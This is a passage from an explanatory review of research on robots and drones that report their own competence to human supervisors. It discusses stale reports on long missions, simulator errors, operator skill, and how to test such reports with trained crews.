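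Letting operators choose the requirement could make reports more useful by matching them to the mission's needs, but it could also mislead an operator who sets an easy requirement and treats the resulting "very good" as general approval. The aircraft paper tested no operators, so it can't show which is more likely. Its results come from 25 simulated flights in each of two wind conditions, and its claim that the reports "should help calibrate human users" is a prediction. For human evidence it relies on the earlier ground-robot work, including the 2024 demonstration in which Conlon was the only supervisor. It also acknowledges that it is not obvious how to present such reports to people supervising much faster vehicles.

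### Longer missions

Advance reports are more likely to go out of date on long missions, according to the navigation study. Suppose each minute of a mission brings a 2 per cent chance of something that invalidates the report, such as a change in the weather. The chance that the report still holds would be about 90 per cent after five minutes, but only about 30 per cent after an hour. A benefit measured on short drives across unchanging maps is therefore likely to shrink if operators get only an advance report.

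In-task reports could restore some of the benefit, but they are harder to produce in the air. A ground robot can stop while it reassesses its chances, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up. The simulations for the drone took about 47 seconds on a laptop. Even if the computing time shrank in proportion to the time left, a report begun in flight would arrive no earlier than about the 47th second of the 60-second mission, long after the drone reached its first site, which took 17 seconds on average in calm air.

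A real Raven can fly for more than an hour. If computing time grew in proportion to mission length, a report on an hour's flight would take about 47 minutes on the same laptop. A faster computer would reduce the wait. So would a cruder simulation, but it could make the report less accurate.

### Busy operators and experienced ones

Participants in the two online studies supervised only one robot, whereas drone crews on search-and-rescue missions may have to fly the aircraft, watch several sensors and follow other information channels for hours or days. These extra duties probably make accurate reports more valuable, but they would also leave operators less time to notice a wrong one. Conlon's 21-person study included other tasks, but its results remain unpublished.

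Operators also learn about a robot by watching it, which could make reports redundant. They can soon judge its average ability, but they also have to learn which tasks are hard for it. They should learn this fairly quickly if the cause of the difficulty is visible and regular, such as loose sand that always slows the robot. If the cause is a failing sensor, the robot may detect it long before the operator can.

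People can supervise a robot poorly even after watching it for dozens of trials. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes in matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded 25 per cent of the time for half the participants and 75 per cent for the rest. People with the poor robot were more likely to withhold corrections it needed, and people with the good robot were more likely to correct it unnecessarily. The researchers had predicted the reverse, expecting people to trust the good robot too much and the poor one too little.

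Fatigue may explain part of this result, since the poorly performing robot needed 48 corrections and the good one only 16. Participants also wrongly believed that the arm was learning from them, so some may have corrected adequate movements to teach it. The experiment suggests that a competence report could still help people who have experience with a robot, but the arm gave no such reports, so the experiment is not evidence that one would have helped here.

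Long use might increase the benefit, because people can learn what the reports mean. Li and Steyvers found that participants with immediate feedback learned within 50 rounds to allow for a program that overstated its confidence. Such learning can only carry over if the phrases in the reports keep their meaning, and the Boulder group's phrases have changed meaning from one study to the next. No published experiment appears to have followed operators who used competence reports for weeks or months, so it is unclear whether practice would make the reports more useful or less necessary.

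### When the simulation is wrong

The navigation robot's simulated drives used the same maps and rules of movement as the test, except perhaps for the degraded robot's random moves. Field robots rarely have such an accurate simulator. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* illustrates how badly predictions can fail without one. In its computer experiments, the software scored how well the robot's measured position matched its predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.88 when the robot's model included a patch of rough ground, 0.16 when the model left the patch out and 0.08 when it left out a wall. An advance report computed from either incomplete model would have omitted the main hazard on the route.

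This problem hardly arose with the simulated aircraft. Its planner used a neural network trained on 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements. That is about 667 hours of such flying, which would be hard to collect with a real aircraft. The training flights and the 25 flights used for each report came from the same simulator, in which the wind was constant and the same everywhere. The study shows that the reports change sensibly with the wind, but it didn't compare them with real flights.

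Simulator errors and operator skill together determine how much a report can add. Take the earlier example from the navigation task, in which half the maps are hard and taking over on a hard map saves 1.5 points on average. Let $r$ be the share of hard maps that the operator recognises unaided and $m$ the share that the robot fails to warn about, and suppose neither gives false alarms on easy maps. An operator who stops using their own judgement and simply follows the reports gains

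$$0.75\,(1-m-r)\text{ points a drive.}$$

An operator who instead takes over whenever either of them sees danger gains $0.75\,(1-m)(1-r)$, provided that the robot's oversights are unrelated to the operator's.

| Hard maps the operator recognises unaided | Gain from following a robot that warns of all hard maps | Gain from following a robot that warns of half | Gain from combining own judgement with that robot's warnings |
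|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Half | 0.38 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.15 | −0.23 | 0.08 |

In this example, skilled operators gain little even from perfect reports, and they do worse if they obey the reports of a robot whose simulator misses half the hazards. They do better to treat the report as a second opinion, which helps only if the robot detects some dangers that they miss. Neither the operator nor the robot will detect a crater hidden from both the camera and the simulator.

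One partial remedy, from Cao and colleagues, is a second assessment that estimates how likely the robot's first prediction of success or failure is to be correct. Operators could rely on their own judgement when this estimate is low, but the second assessment may also be unreliable in conditions the robot has never encountered.

### What a constrained task can establish

The artificial conditions of these experiments are also a strength. On a real mission, a robot would report poor competence mostly on difficult ground, so any failures that followed could be due to the ground rather than the operator's response to the report. The navigation study avoided this problem by comparing tasks with and without reports in random order. Jiang and colleagues defend their simulator for a similar reason. Every participant saw the same recording until they intervened, so differences in the robot's behavior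 could not explain differences in when they intervened. The researchers accept that allowing only one intervention per mission kept people from showing their natural strategies, and that realistic tunnel maps do not capture all the uncertainty of the field.

These controlled experiments support the claim that reports can improve outcomes for people like the participants, on tasks like theirs. They also give some reason to expect a benefit elsewhere, as long as the robot has accurate information that the operator lacks and the operator has a better option when the robot reports low competence. They don't show how large that benefit would be, because the share of failures that reports prevent depends on the stakes, the operator's skill and the mix of easy and hard tasks. In the experiments, the researchers determined all three, either directly or through their choice of participants.

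People in these experiments could make use of accurate reports, but they had one robot, clear payoffs and no distractions. This is enough to justify trying reports with trained operators, but not yet to justify depending on them. A negative result would have carried over more easily, because if people could not use accurate reports under these conditions, there would be little reason to expect busy operators to do so in the field.

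Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent two decades on realistic simulator studies of process control, prefer to build knowledge through experiments in complex work environments. Their approach is attractive for studying competence reports because operators in a real control room would also have to attend to alarms, procedures and colleagues' advice. An online study that displays one phrase above a map cannot show how operators would weigh these sources against each other.

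Experiments of this kind can be done with trained operators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes three that used a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and licensed crews to test displays that show the automation's activities and limits. The nuclear industry has an advantage here because US regulations have long required plants to have simulators for operator tests, as *Novices as models of expert operators* explains. The same paper reports that trained operators were still so hard to recruit for research that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the University of Central Florida used college students as stand-ins.

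After its first three experiments, the NRC decided to use a full-scale simulator to check whether the findings held for formerly licensed operators. Researchers studying competence reports could similarly use online studies to choose between kinds of report, then test the best one on trained operators in a smaller experiment. Because so few trained operators are available (Jiang and colleagues found only five experienced participants), each operator should work both with and without reports.
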